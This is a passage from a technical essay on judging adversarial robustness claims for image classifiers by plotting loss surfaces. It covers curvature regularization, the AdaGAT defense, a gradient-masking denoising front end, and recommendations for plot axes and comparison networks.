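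Networks with lower curvature aren't always more robust. When You and Lee added the new loss to Wong's random-start method, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 43.34% to 38.48%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by 13 percentage points. They suggest that Wong's method produces poor training examples, and that the new loss then smooths the surface in uninformative regions. If so, a network can become smoother in places that don't matter to an attacker. On a larger network, the same combination raised AutoAttack accuracy from 45.18% to 46.65%.

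The scale of the logits may also contribute to the flatness. The new loss includes the adversarial logit pairing penalty with a fixed weight, which discourages large logits. Smaller logits can flatten the cross-entropy surface without making the network more robust. A plot of the rescaled logit margin would rule out this effect.

A flat loss surface can also mislead when the input is already close to the decision boundary. For example, one two-class network might have a loss of 0.05 at the original image and 0.55 at the worst point in the ε-ball, while another goes from 0.65 to 0.75. The second network's loss rises only a fifth as much, but only the second network makes a mistake, because its loss crosses ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the value at the decision boundary.

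The other method trains a large network alongside a small guide network, and uses the guide's outputs on unaltered images as targets for the large network's outputs on attacked ones. *AdaGAT* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds a loss that keeps the guide from getting too far ahead of the large network. Its plots use the direction found by 20 steps of PGD and a random sign direction, and show a flatter surface than the baseline method's. The team repeated the plot with a different random direction.

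Accuracy under AutoAttack also rose, from 52.23% to 53.87%, so the network that looks better in the plots is also better under attack, but the plots add little to that evidence. A gain of 1.64 percentage points is a net change of about 164 images in a test set of 10,000. If the loss around a single image looks flatter, the difference must either be specific to that image or reflect something that rarely changes whether the network is right, such as the scale of the logits. Liu and colleagues don't give the range of their axes or the number of images they plotted, so it is hard to tell which.

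The first axis also depends on PGD. If the new training had made PGD less effective without removing adversarial examples, the surface along PGD's direction would also have become flatter. AutoAttack's result makes this less likely, but the plot couldn't have ruled it out.

### A masked network made from ordinary parts

A good test for any plotting method is a network whose gradients are known to be masked for no obvious reason. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) produced such networks in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* by putting a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier. The denoising network is differentiable and has a skip connection, which adds its input directly to its output and usually helps gradients flow. It contains no rounding, no randomness and no step that should make gradients vanish.

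The team kept the classifier's weights fixed and trained the front end on PGD examples for at most one epoch, with a low learning rate of around 10⁻⁶. Afterward, the front end still passed images through almost unchanged. The table shows the accuracy of one such network on 500 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255.

| Attack on ResNet-18 with the front end | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps and 5 restarts | 88% |
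| AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks | 75% |
| PGD with slopes estimated from loss values | 5% |
| Square Attack | 1% |
| PGD with the front end bypassed | 0% |

The last attack computes the gradient of the original classifier alone and uses it to attack the full network. It fooled the network on every image, so the front end had made adversarial examples hard to find without removing them. The same method worked on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and with both vision transformers and convolutional networks.

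Boytsov and colleagues checked a larger network of the same kind for numerical problems and found none. No gradient was infinite or undefined. Only 10% to 30% of gradient entries were smaller than 0.01, as in a network trained on unaltered images, so a check for vanishing gradients would not have flagged a problem. The main difference was that the front end made the extreme values one or two orders of magnitude larger.

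Their paper doesn't include a plot of the loss over inputs, so it doesn't show which shape defeats the attacks. One possibility is a very fine ripple. Because the front end barely changes the image, the height of the loss should stay close to that of the original classifier, but a tiny ripple can still dominate the slope. For example, let t be the distance along a harmful direction in units of ε, and suppose that

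L(t) = 0.2 + 3t + 0.01 sin(10,000t)

The ripple's height is less than 1% of the total rise, so a normal plot would show a straight, steep slope. But the gradient swings between −97 and 103, and it points backward over 49% of the distance. An attack that followed it would do little better than one that chose its direction at random, while an attack that compared losses at well-separated points would climb easily. A ripple like this would fit the large gradient values and the success of the gradient-free attacks, but the accuracies alone are not enough to confirm it.

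If this explanation is right, a plot with a harmful axis would correctly show that the network is fragile but would not reveal the masking. A plot along the network's gradient and a random direction might reveal neither the fragility nor the masking. An axis toward the bypass attack's result would end at a misclassified point for every image in the sample, because that attack never failed. Comparing the gradient with the slope between neighboring grid points would reveal the ripple in any of these plots.

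Some simpler checks also caught the problem. When the team increased ε, the accuracy of networks with the front end fell slowly and didn't reach zero even at ε = 1, where an attacker can replace the whole image. Square Attack exposed the masking in a single network, but it was much weaker against an ensemble that chose one of three such networks at random for each query. It reduced the ensemble's accuracy only to 74%, while bypassing the front ends reduced it to 3%. A researcher who had tested only the ensemble, and plotted its loss only along its own gradients, could easily have believed that it was robust.

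### What makes a plot informative

No pair of axes suits every purpose, so a useful set of plots includes several planes through each image.

| Axis | Most useful for finding | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sign direction | Noise and jumps | Most slope and curvature |
| The network's own sign gradient | Bends and bumps on the attack's path | Harm in directions the gradient doesn't indicate |
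| Another network's sign gradient | Slopes that the defense hides | Weaknesses that the other network doesn't share |
| Direction to a known adversarial example | Obstacles between the image and the error | Every image that no attack has broken |

If a defense adds a component to an existing classifier, the classifier without that component is usually the best source for the third kind of axis. This worked for the front end. Removing CrossMax when crafting the attack was similarly effective against *Ensemble everything everywhere*.

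The plots should cover about 30 images chosen at random and, as a separate group, any images on which the attacks disagree. Each plot needs to show its range in pixel values, the grid spacing, an outline of the ε-ball and a numbered loss scale. For a randomized defense, it also needs to include the number of random draws and whether every grid point used the same draws. Each surface needs a wide view and a close-up.

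Evaluators should plot the same planes for an undefended network and an adversarially trained one with the same architecture. The undefended network shows how steep the loss can get along those axes. If its loss also looks flat, the axes are too weak to test anything. The adversarially trained network shows how flat the surface is when robustness is real and how many bumps are normal. The bumps need this comparison because Mosbach's team found an odd-looking surface around a network that held up under attack.

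A deliberately broken network is a useful third comparison. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing new attacks on models built to fail, and the same idea applies to plots. A researcher can multiply an undefended network's logits by 1,000, or train a network with FGSM until its robustness collapses, and then plot its loss with the same settings. If the broken network's surface looks as smooth and safe as the new defense's, the plot isn't evidence that the defense is free of masked gradients.

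All of this takes less compute than a 100-step PGD attack on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For 30 images, four planes and four networks, a 41-by-41 grid takes about 807,000 evaluations of the loss. The attack needs a million gradients, each of which takes more compute than an evaluation.
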